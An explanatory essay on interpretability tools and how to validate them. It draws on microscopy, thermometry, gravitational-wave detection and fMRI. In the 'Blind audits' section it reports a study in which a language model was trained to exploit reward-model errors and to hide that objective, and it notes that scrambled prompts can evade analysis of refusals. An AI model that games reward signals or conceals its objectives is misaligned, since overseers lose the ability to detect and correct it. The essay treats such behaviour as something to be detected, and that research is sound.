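Training produces numbered latents without names. To label one, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the passages where the latent is most active, and looks for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose strongest examples nearly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand examples matched the label. Examples with strong activations matched well, but those with weaker activations included other San Francisco landmarks. This might mean that the latent represents something broader, the dictionary separates features imperfectly, or the network's own features interfere with each other.

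This procedure checks whether the subject is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to check the reverse, whether the latent is active whenever the subject is present. They also chose these latents because they were easy to interpret, so the results do not show how well labels fit latents in general.

Arithmetic is a rare case where researchers could check a label completely. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each latent was active. From text examples alone, they had labelled one latent "the sum ends in 5". The plot showed that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The text examples had misled them because a 5 kept appearing just after the latent was active. They found many mistakes of this kind, and they expect labels to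 be worse for subjects such as the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

### Transcoders and the cross-layer version

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's state at one place. It doesn't show how an MLP layer turns one state into the next, which is hard to trace through the layer's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that affects another latent after the MLP layer. An experiment can show this effect in one sentence, but the same latent may have no effect in another sentence because different neurons are active.

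Their solution was to use a transcoder, which has the same equations but a different target. It takes in what the MLP layer takes in, and training compares its output with what the layer puts out:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Because the transcoder replaces the whole layer, a researcher can follow a computation from latent to latent without going through the neurons. If both latents are at the same token, the direct contribution of an early latent to a later one is the early latent's activation multiplied by a number that is the same for every input. That number measures how closely the early latent's decoder direction lines up with the later latent's encoder row.

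To test whether transcoder latents are harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder latents, Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 of each and tried to interpret every one without knowing which kind it was. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the others. The test was small and run by the people proposing the method, but it gives no sign that transcoders are harder to interpret.

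Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The rebuilt output of layer 5, for example, is the sum of contributions from latents in layers 1 to 5. They also replaced ReLU with a function that sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. Their penalty levels off as a latent becomes more active, so it shrinks the strongest latents less.

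The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers. On average 235 were active at each token, fewer than one in 100,000, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. Training used about 16 billion tokens. Training on smaller models takes much less computation. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a public software library for such transcoders, reports training one with 65,536 latents per layer on the open model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight graphics processors.

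The cross-layer design makes the pictures simpler. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input to the answer took 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. The longer picture included a chain of seven latents, all for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version merged into latents at the first layer. However, the network itself has no connections that skip its layers' computations in quite this way. Ameisen and colleagues also saw latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the shorter picture doesn't show. If the network does work this way, the cross-layer picture is simpler partly because it misrepresents the computation.

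### Building an attribution graph

The transcoder then replaces all the model's MLP layers, which gives the replacement model. This is a fairly rough copy, since an error in one layer affects the input to the next. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts that the original got right without being very confident, so the replacement would probably do better on ordinary text.

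To study one prompt, researchers correct the copy so that it matches the original model. They run the original and, at every layer and token, record the difference between the real MLP output and the rebuilt one, then add this difference back as an error node. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the factors it uses to rescale its activations, and hold both fixed. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

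This exact match is not evidence that the transcoders are good. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders miss. Useless transcoders would also give an exact match, with everything of interest in the error nodes. The match also holds only for the unmodified prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation can fail as soon as one moves away.

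The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible outputs. With attention and rescaling held fixed, each edge is a simple product:

contribution = activation of the source × weight from source to target

A target's total input, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming edges. If a source latent is active at 2.0 and its weight to the target is 0.6, it contributes 1.2. If the only other input is 0.5 from an error node, the total is 1.7, and 29% of it (0.5 / 1.7) is unexplained. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher who traces the graph backwards has to stop there.

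Contributions can also be negative. If a third source lowered the target's input by 0.4, the total would fall to 1.3. But the usual scores add the absolute values of contributions, so the unexplained share would be 0.5 out of 2.1, or 24%. The graph would look more complete, although the error node would still contribute 0.5.

Researchers summarise the gaps with two scores, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error node. It is stricter because the explained shares multiply along a path. If 71% of the input is explained at each of three steps, only about 36% of the influence avoids error nodes.

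On one prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports 0.90 and 0.62 for its own design, and *CLT-Forge* reports about 0.95 and 0.8 on two small models. These figures do not show which method is best because the models and prompts differ, but in every case a fair amount of influence passes through error nodes.

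An average can also hide a complete failure on some inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. They think the transcoder did badly because it was trained on little text of this kind. This is a serious weakness in a tool for AI safety, since people who try to get round a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

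Attribution graphs have another gap because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why attention went to that word. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the letter of the right option reaching the output but not how the model identified that option. Later versions of the method have begun to trace attention. The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when the answer depends on their having been suppressed.

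### Pruning and grouping

A full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence, which leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, 55 nodes gave 0.70 and 27 nodes gave 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues say that the threshold is arbitrary and that they picked it by hand to keep the graphs readable.

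A person then groups the remaining nodes. When the 18-layer model read "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continued with "DAG", three latents were active on the word "Digital", each for a different spelling or context. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three into one box, called a supernode. The simple diagrams that most readers see, such as the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin, consist of these boxes.

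Some grouping of latents is hard to avoid because they are often narrower than what a researcher wants to describe. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another way to reduce the manual work.

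Researchers who group latents by hand have a lot of freedom, and may group them to fit a mechanism they expect. Lindsey and colleagues limit this risk by fixing their labels and groups before they measure the effects of changing the model's activations. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not show how many other groupings would have looked just as convincing.

### A stain more than a lens

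An optician can work out what a lens will do from its shape and glass, before anyone puts a specimen under it. Nobody can do that for a sparse dictionary, because it has to be trained on the activations of the network being studied. This difference weakens the microscope analogy most. Users can learn a lens's faults once, because it blurs every slide in the same way, but a dictionary for another network, or another layer of the same one, may have different faults.

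A sparse dictionary is more like a stain, because it shows what fits its assumptions, just as a stain shows what its chemistry binds to. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders "impose constraints that shape what can be detected" and that no single design will suit every way a network might store concepts. The comparison is slightly too generous to the dictionary, since a dye stays the same whatever tissue it touches, whereas a dictionary changes with the network activations it is trained on.

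Training also starts from random numbers, which is one reason dictionaries trained independently on the same network can differ in their individual latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents closely match single neurons. The other latents varied more across repeated training runs and moved less from their random starting values.

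Sparse dictionaries have a further weakness: their users have to assume that the network's features are sparse. If the features aren't sparse, training will still produce sparse latents, because it penalises dense ones. Some modern light microscopes also rely on sparsity. They get past Abbe's limit by making only a few fluorescent molecules shine at a time, so that the blurs do not overlap and a computer can find the centre of each. But the microscopist creates this sparsity in the specimen and can see whether it is there.

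Sparse dictionaries also have no equivalent of Abbe's formula. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss falls in a regular way as they use more computing power, but the loss does not measure how similar two features can be before the dictionary merges them. Without such a limit, a missing latent is hard to interpret, because the network may lack the feature, or the dictionary may be too small, too sparse or trained on the wrong text.

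Other differences favour interpretability. A computer can record every activation in a network exactly. Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that neuroscientists can record only some neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, whereas researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network for as many inputs as they like. Staining a cell usually kills it, but training dictionaries on a network's activations leaves the network unchanged.

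Researchers can also copy the network, run it again on the same input and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Two groups with access to the model can therefore examine the same specimen. Nobody could check Leeuwenhoek's work this way after the Royal Society lost his slides. Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders cannot repeat that work on the same model, though they can apply the method to open models.

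Perhaps the most useful advantage of a sparse dictionary is that the researcher knows the real activation x as well as the reconstruction x̂. The researcher can subtract x̂ from x at every token to measure exactly how much is missing, and the error nodes add this remainder to the graph. Few optical instruments let their users measure losses this completely. Someone looking at a stained slice, for example, has no perfect record of the living tissue to compare it with.

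The error accounts only for what the dictionary has left out, so it doesn't show what the dictionary may have added. In the example with three arrows, latent values of 1, 0, 0 and of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 both leave an error of zero. Only someone who already knew which features the network had stored, or who could find out by changing them, could tell which description was right.

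## Testing an instrument on specimens whose structure is known

In the 1820s and 1830s, microscope buyers had no formula for the finest detail a lens could show, and the makers' claims were hard to check. They began to compare lenses on test objects, specimens with markings so fine that only a good lens shows them. According to the conference paper *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy*, the physician C. R. Goring and the optician Andrew Pritchard borrowed the idea from astronomy in 1830. Popular test objects included insect scales and diatoms, whose hard shells carry rows of closely spaced lines or dots.

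### Diatoms and ruled glass

Diatoms made poor standards because they vary. The physician Wallich, in *On the Markings of the Diatomaceæ in common use as Test-objects*, put the variation in line spacing at about 5 to 50%, depending on the species. *Pleurosigma fasciola* was known as one of the severest tests, but some shells were much easier than others. Some opticians took advantage of this by choosing an easy shell, which could make a mediocre lens look excellent, and buyers often learned what a lens could do only after paying for it.

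A worse problem was that microscopists could learn what the markings were only by looking through a microscope. Most authorities thought that the shell of *Pleurosigma angulatum* had hexagonal pits, and an enlarged photograph seemed to settle the matter. Wallich, who thought it had diamond-shaped bumps, objected that a camera records whatever image the lens forms, and that a badly centred light could make hexagonal dots look triangular or square. So microscopists could use a diatom to tell which of two lenses revealed more lines, but not which was right when the lenses gave different pictures.

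Wallich wanted a standard made to a known pattern, and Friedrich Adolph Nobert, a clockmaker in Pomerania, was already making one. Nobert had built a machine for dividing circles into equal parts, and in the 1840s he worked out how to use it to rule parallel lines on glass. Turner describes the plates in *Nobert, Friedrich Adolph*. The first had ten bands of lines, spaced 2.25 micrometres apart in the coarsest band and 0.56 in the finest. Whenever better lenses resolved the finest band, Nobert made a new plate with finer bands. He made seven kinds between 1845 and 1873, and the finest lines on the last were 0.11 micrometres apart.

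In 1868 a dispute arose over a test plate on which Nobert had ruled nineteen bands of lines, spaced from about 2.3 micrometres apart down to about 0.23. Charles Stodder of Boston reported that he and a colleague had seen the lines of the nineteenth band, which even Nobert had not managed. They had not counted the lines, and Stodder thought counting them was impossible. The American army surgeon Woodward reported in *Remarks on the nineteen-band Test-plate of Nobert* (1868) that he had also seen sharp lines there with several lenses, and that his colleague Edward Curtis had photographed them. When they counted the lines in the seventeenth band, they found 30 in one photograph and 40 in another, but Nobert had ruled 51.

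Woodward had already explained away one warning, an earlier photograph that showed 37 lines in the sixteenth band and 40 in the seventeenth. He and Curtis decided that part of each band must have been out of focus. Nobert supposed that Curtis had photographed the wrong bands, a sensible guess because the twelfth and thirteenth bands do have 37 and 40 lines. Woodward eventually concluded that he had seen true lines only as far as the fifteenth band.

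Sullivant wrote in *Notes on Mr. Charles Stodder's Paper entitled "Nobert's Test-Plate and Modern Microscopes"* (1868) that true and false lines look exactly alike on the finest bands, so nobody should trust lines without counting them, measuring them and comparing the result with the maker's figures. False lines appear most readily when the light comes in at a slant and the lens is working at its limit. More magnification did not remove them, and Woodward's most powerful lens did slightly worse than a weaker one from the same maker. Woodward finally resolved the nineteenth band in 1869, according to Luminous-Lint's *Photomicroscopy of Joseph Janvier Woodward (1833-1884)*. Abbe's formula implies that no microscope using visible light could resolve the finest band on Nobert's last plate, so anyone who saw sharp lines there was seeing false ones.

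This test works only if the plate has the structure its maker claims. Sullivant openly assumed it did, because no one had yet found an error on a Nobert plate. Turner and Savile Bradbury published an electron microscope study of the finest plate in 1966, more than ninety years after Nobert began selling it.

### Weber's detectors and the experimenters' regress

Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, counts calibration among the main reasons for believing an experimental result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), by Franklin and Slobodan Perovic, gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that splits light into its component wavelengths. If the spectrometer reproduces the known lines of hydrogen, experimenters have a reason to trust what it shows for an unfamiliar substance. Hydrogen serves as a surrogate for the substance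 they want to measure, and the argument assumes that an instrument that measures the surrogate correctly will also measure the target correctly.

The sociologist Harry Collins questioned this assumption in his book *Changing Order* (1985). Suppose physicists build a detector for something never detected before. They can trust its result if the detector is good, but a good detector is one that gives the right result. They don't know whether the right result is a signal or no signal until they have a good detector. Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress.

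Collins thinks many experiments escape the regress easily. One physicist he studied had great trouble building a copy of a type of laser, but always knew whether it worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Collins's main example of the regress is a harder case, Joseph Weber's search for gravitational waves.

Weber tried to detect gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, which a passing wave should set vibrating, and looked for moments when two bars far apart responded together. From 1969 he reported that he was detecting waves, at about a thousand times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. Franklin (2010) recounts in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that these groups also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and recovered them with their own method of analysis. Neither Weber nor his critics could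 find such pulses with Weber's method. The critics found other faults, including a programming error that had produced false coincidences. By 1975 almost all physicists had rejected Weber's claim.

Collins argues that the pulses did not have to settle the matter, because Weber could have denied that they resembled gravitational waves. He could even have refused calibrations that used the gravity of moving masses, which acts at close range and is not a wave. Collins thinks Weber could have sustained his case for longer by refusing the calibration.

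Franklin replies that the critics had good reasons for their verdict and did not just negotiate it. Weber suggested, for example, that real waves might produce longer pulses than the artificial ones, and that his method would detect longer pulses better. The critics searched for longer pulses and ran his method on their own data, and still found nothing. Weber also suggested that his bars might hold stored energy that a weak wave could release. To test this, Ronald Drever and his colleagues spent two months feeding in pulses too weak to detect, and none became detectable. They also sent in five equal pulses in a row to see whether the first would use up the stored energy, but the response stayed the same.

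Collins is right that testing with a surrogate cannot prove that the surrogate resembles its target. He also says that Franklin misreads him and that he never called the critics irrational. But Drever's experiments suggest that the regress is less of a problem than it looks. If Weber had rejected the pulses, he would have had to say what they lacked, and someone could then have built a surrogate that had it. This could go on for a long time, but each round would leave fewer reasons to reject the surrogate.

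Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that gravitational waves are an unusual case, because in most experiments the surrogate signal is clearly adequate. Interpretability researchers are in a position more like Weber's, because they have no undisputed list of a language model's features to test their tools against, as spectroscopists have with hydrogen.

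### Thermometers without a true temperature

Early thermometer makers had no true temperature to compare their readings with. They marked the liquid's height in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divided the distance into equal parts. The readings in between are correct only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms, and the makers couldn't check that without already knowing the temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang, who tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), calls this circularity the problem of nomic measurement.

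Different liquids expand differently. NYU lecture notes on Chang's book compare three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

Thermometer makers could rule out water without knowing the true temperature. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C and then expands, so a water thermometer shows the same height at 0°C and at about 8°C, although anyone can feel that one is warmer. Choosing between mercury and air was harder. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type still agreed when he made them differently. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air of different densities.

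Regnault had not proved that air expands evenly. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that he could always have varied something else, and that physicists eventually had to judge the agreement good enough. Chang thinks science often progresses this way, using an imperfect standard to build a better one, which then corrects the first.

Regnault's test is useful for sparse dictionaries because it needs no list of true features. Researchers apply it by training several dictionaries on the same network from different random starting values, and individual latents do not always pass. The thermometers also show that an instrument can be right on known specimens and wrong elsewhere. All three were exactly right at the points where their makers had checked them, but they differed by up to 24 degrees between those points.

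### Planting features in artificial activations

Interpretability researchers can make specimens of known structure far more easily than Nobert could. They can choose some directions as features, decide how often each is present, and add up the ones present in each sample to get an artificial activation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on planted features and found superposition when the features were rarely present. Other researchers then trained sparse dictionaries on artificial activations and checked whether the latents matched the planted directions.

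Those checks were fairly easy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the dictionaries typically had only about twice as many latents as the activations had dimensions, whereas dictionaries for real models may have 32 to 256 times as many. They set a harder test, planting 3,200 features as random directions in 100-dimensional activations, with about 20 present in an average sample.

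They trained dictionaries of four current designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They gave each dictionary the correct number of latents and the correct average number active, though nobody knows either number for a real model. They then found the latent closest in direction to each planted feature, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at a right angle.

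| How often features appear | Design | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some much more often than others | TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| Some much more often than others | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 71% | 7 to 9% |
| All equally often | TopK | not compared here | 99.9% |
| All equally often | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none |

Korznikov and colleagues consider unequal feature frequencies more realistic. With unequal frequencies, nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8 when the frequencies were equal.

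A dictionary can explain most of the variance while recovering few of the features. Suppose there are ten features at right angles to each other, each with strength 1 when present. The first appears in 7.2% of samples and each of the others in 0.3%. A feature that is present in a fraction p of the samples adds p(1 − p) to the variance, so the first adds 0.072 × 0.928, or about 0.067, and the other nine together add about 0.027. A dictionary with a perfect latent for the first feature and none for the others recovers only one feature in ten, but it explains 0.067 / 0.094, or about 71%, of the variance.

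The planted frequencies in the experiment were almost as uneven, ranging from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000 and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all appearances, and the rarest half for less than 1%, so a dictionary could miss 1,600 features and lose hardly any explained variance.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because three designs also failed when all the features were equally common. A dictionary can also rebuild an activation from the wrong parts. Suppose a planted feature points north-east, and the dictionary has one latent pointing north and another pointing east. With both latents at 0.71 the reconstruction is perfect, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the feature, so neither is a good match. This uses two latents where one would do, but when 20 features are present at once,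 the dictionary may find 20 wrong latents that add up to nearly the right total. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it keeps a fixed number of latents for every sample, which allows fewer such alternatives.

TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the test could be passed. But TopK also benefited from being set to keep the right number of latents. In the experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, it did far worse when it kept 50 latents instead of 20. Another design in that experiment recovered every planted feature when its settings covered the right range of frequencies, but only 3.9% of them when they did not. These tests therefore give little reason to prefer one design over another for language models.

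They do give a strong reason not to treat explained variance as evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, but a dictionary could reach that figure whether it had found most of the model's features or very few. Korznikov and colleagues also found that, on real models, dictionaries with some parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as normal ones.

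### Networks with a known program inside

Artificial activations can test a dictionary but not an attribution graph, because they involve no computation for the graph to trace. To test a graph, researchers need a whole network whose workings they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes software that builds such networks without training them. It takes a program, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each token occurs, and converts it directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match steps a transformer can carry out. The researcher then knows which layer computes each variable and where the network stores it.

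These networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own place in the residual stream, so a dictionary has no superposition to undo. Lindner and colleagues partly fixed this by compressing the residual stream, which forced variables to share space.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to implement circuits they had chosen, which produced weights more like those of an ordinary model. Suppose the intended program adds some numbers and then checks whether the sum is even. The researchers choose a component of the network to hold the sum, run the network on two inputs, and copy that component's activation from one run into the other. They train the network to give the answer that the program would give if its sum were swapped in the same way. They also swap the activations of components that have no role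 in the program, and train the network to keep its answer unchanged.

*InterpBench* is a collection of networks with known circuits for comparing methods that search for circuits automatically. Mueller and colleagues (2025) included one of these networks in *MIB*, a larger benchmark that otherwise uses ordinary language models. They can score a method against the true connections in the *InterpBench* network, but for the ordinary models they have to rely on indirect measures, such as how well a model still works when they keep only the circuit the method found.

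Networks that learn board games are useful test specimens, although their structure is only partly known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on networks that had learned chess and Othello from records of moves. Nobody planted features in these networks, but a researcher can work out from the moves where every piece is, and check whether a latent is active exactly when, say, there is a knight on f3. The dictionaries recovered the board less completely than simple detectors trained on the correct answers, so they had missed some of the information in the activations. This test can't fully check a dictionary, because the rules of chess determine what is on the board but not how the network represents it.

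### Blind audits

Woodward was an honest observer, but he took false lines for real ones until he counted them. Someone who tests a tool on a network they built themselves can make a similar mistake, because they know what they should find and may too readily accept a picture that seems to show it. The physicists of LIGO, the project that detected gravitational waves in 2015, dealt with this by planting signals in secret. According to LIGO, a few chosen members could add false signals to the data, or add none, and they sealed the answer in an envelope until the analysis was complete.

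In 2010 the detectors recorded a strong signal, nicknamed the Big Dog. The physicists analysed it and wrote a paper about the discovery, then opened the envelope in 2011 and learned that the signal was a fake. LIGO (2017) presents the main benefit of such a test as psychological. Whether physicists hoped for a discovery or suspected a fake, they always had a reason to doubt that they were right.

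Anthropic ran a similar test on a language model, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting many of these errors, and afterwards trained it not to admit this. The model also exploited errors that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

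Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse dictionaries, searches through the training data, and deceptive prompts that exposed the objective.

This is good evidence that people with full access can find an objective that a model has learned to hide. It is weaker evidence that sparse dictionaries help, because the three teams also had training data that contained the invented documents, and four teams are too few to separate the effects of the tools. A fairer test of dictionaries would give some teams everything except the dictionary.

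*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools on a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts to the model and examine its answers. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent much, so a poor result may reflect the agent's skill as well as the quality of the tool.

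### Making planted structure less easy

A planted feature may be easier to find than one a network learned for itself, or may have a different form. Korznikov and colleagues' features are straight directions that appear independently of one another. In real text, subjects occur together, some are special cases of others, and a network may store some as curves. Hidden objectives have a different weakness as test cases, because researchers usually add them at the end of training with a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after such training. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the training, even on the first few words of unrelated text. An auditor could therefore find a hidden objective by detecting recent training, which would not help with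 an objective that developed gradually.

In *AuditBench*, models that learned a planted behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour. This is a reason for caution about the 2025 audit, which relied heavily on invented documents.

A failure on a known specimen is usually more informative than a success. If a dictionary misses most of the planted features even when its assumptions hold and its settings are correct, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a language model. A dictionary that finds them all may still fail on features that are curved or closely related.

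Researchers can reduce this weakness by building the suspected difference into the specimen, as Drever did in answering Weber. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the narrow training removed most of the traces, so future audits can use models trained this way, which are harder to read. Researchers can also plant features that are curved or that tend to occur together.

The bands on Nobert's plates got finer in known steps, so his customers could find out how fine a detail their lenses resolved decades before Abbe published a formula. Researchers could make a similar graded series for sparse dictionaries by planting features that are rarer and rarer, or closer and closer in direction, and recording where each design begins to miss or merge them. Korznikov and colleagues have already done some of this for rarity.

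Another advantage of LIGO's false signals was that they appeared among the detectors' real noise. A researcher could similarly add a known direction to a language model's real activations, at a known rate, before training a dictionary on them. The planted feature would then have to compete for a latent with the features the model had learned by itself. A colleague could choose the direction and keep it secret until the analysis was finished.

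## Testing an instrument where there is nothing to find

Testing an instrument on a known specimen shows whether it can find a structure that is there, but not whether it would show the same structure in a specimen that lacks it. To learn that, researchers need to test such a specimen, called a blank. A chemist who tests river water for lead also tests pure water, because any lead she finds might have come from the glassware.

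A convincing picture means little until someone has tested the tool on blanks, which are specimens known to lack the structure it is meant to show. Suppose a tool gives a convincing picture of 90% of the specimens that have the structure, and a researcher initially thinks a new specimen has a 50% chance of having it. If the tool also gives a convincing picture of 5% of blanks, getting such a picture of the new specimen should raise the researcher's confidence to 0.90 / 0.95, or about 95%. If it does so for 80% of blanks, confidence should rise only to 0.90 / 1.70, or about 53%. The picture can look the same in both cases, so the researcher can't tell them apart by studying it more closely.

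### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. Researchers usually test each voxel separately to see whether its signal changes during a task.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in the scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They counted a voxel as active if it belonged to a group of at least three and noise alone would produce such a large change less than once in a thousand tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and some formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues also report a smaller cluster in the spinal column. After they corrected for the number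 of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a relaxed threshold of 25%.

With 8,064 tests, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false hit, chance alone should produce about eight. Sixteen is twice that, but neighbouring voxels are not independent, partly because the software blurs the images before testing them. False hits therefore come in clumps, and their number can vary a lot from scan to scan.

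Corrections were already available in all the main software packages, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues found no correction in 67 of 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a figure of 41% without correction among 241 studies from 2007 to 2012.

The standard corrections completely removed the false result from the salmon scan, but people often cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) blame this misreading on the salmon article's only brain image, which shows the results before correction. Because the original data have been lost, the team scanned another dead fish, using a flashing checkerboard, and again found clusters before correction and none after.

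### The same arithmetic for latents

Sparse dictionaries raise the same problem. Suppose a researcher tests each of a dictionary's 16,384 latents for a response to the sentiment of film reviews, using a significance threshold of p = 0.001. If none of them respond to sentiment, about 16 will still pass by chance (16,384 × 0.001). If 80 pass, roughly one in five is probably a false hit.

The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, each latent would need a p-value below 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. This is safe but misses many real effects. A milder approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the latents reported. To limit that rate to 10%, the usual method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than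 its rank × 0.1 / 16,384. If that is the 80th, the researcher reports the first 80 latents, all with p-values below about 0.0005.

A researcher who browses a dictionary for a good example is also running many tests, even without calculating p-values. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

### Einstein from noise

Correcting for the number of tests does not help when the analysis itself creates the structure. The best-known example comes from cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers work out the shape of a molecule from images of many frozen copies. Each image is extremely noisy, so they line up a large number of images and average them to cancel the noise. To line the images up, they often compare each one with a template, a guess at what the molecule looks like.

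In 2009 Maxim Shatsky and colleagues used a photograph of Albert Einstein as the template and 1,000 images of pure noise as the data. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reprints the result, in which Einstein's face appears.

*Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) explains why this happens. The computer slides each noise image across the template, finds where the two match best, and shifts the image there before averaging. The average would fade to a flat grey without these shifts, but they line up each image's best chance resemblance to Einstein, so the resemblances add up.

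Suppose we align rows of 100 random pixels, with mean brightness 0 and standard deviation 1, to a template with a single bright pixel. Each row matches best when it is shifted so that its brightest pixel lines up with the template's. That pixel has a brightness of about 2.5 on average, while the other 99 average almost 0. Averaging many shifted rows therefore produces one bright pixel on a flat background, just like the template.

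More data makes this worse. With 100 rows, the leftover noise in each background pixel is about 0.1, and with 10,000 rows it is about 0.01, while the bright pixel stays at 2.5. The copy is less exact for a photograph. An image can be written as a sum of waves, and Balanov and colleagues prove that the positions of the waves in the average converge to those in the template as the number of images grows, though their strengths need not. The positions largely determine edges and outlines, which is why viewers recognise the face.

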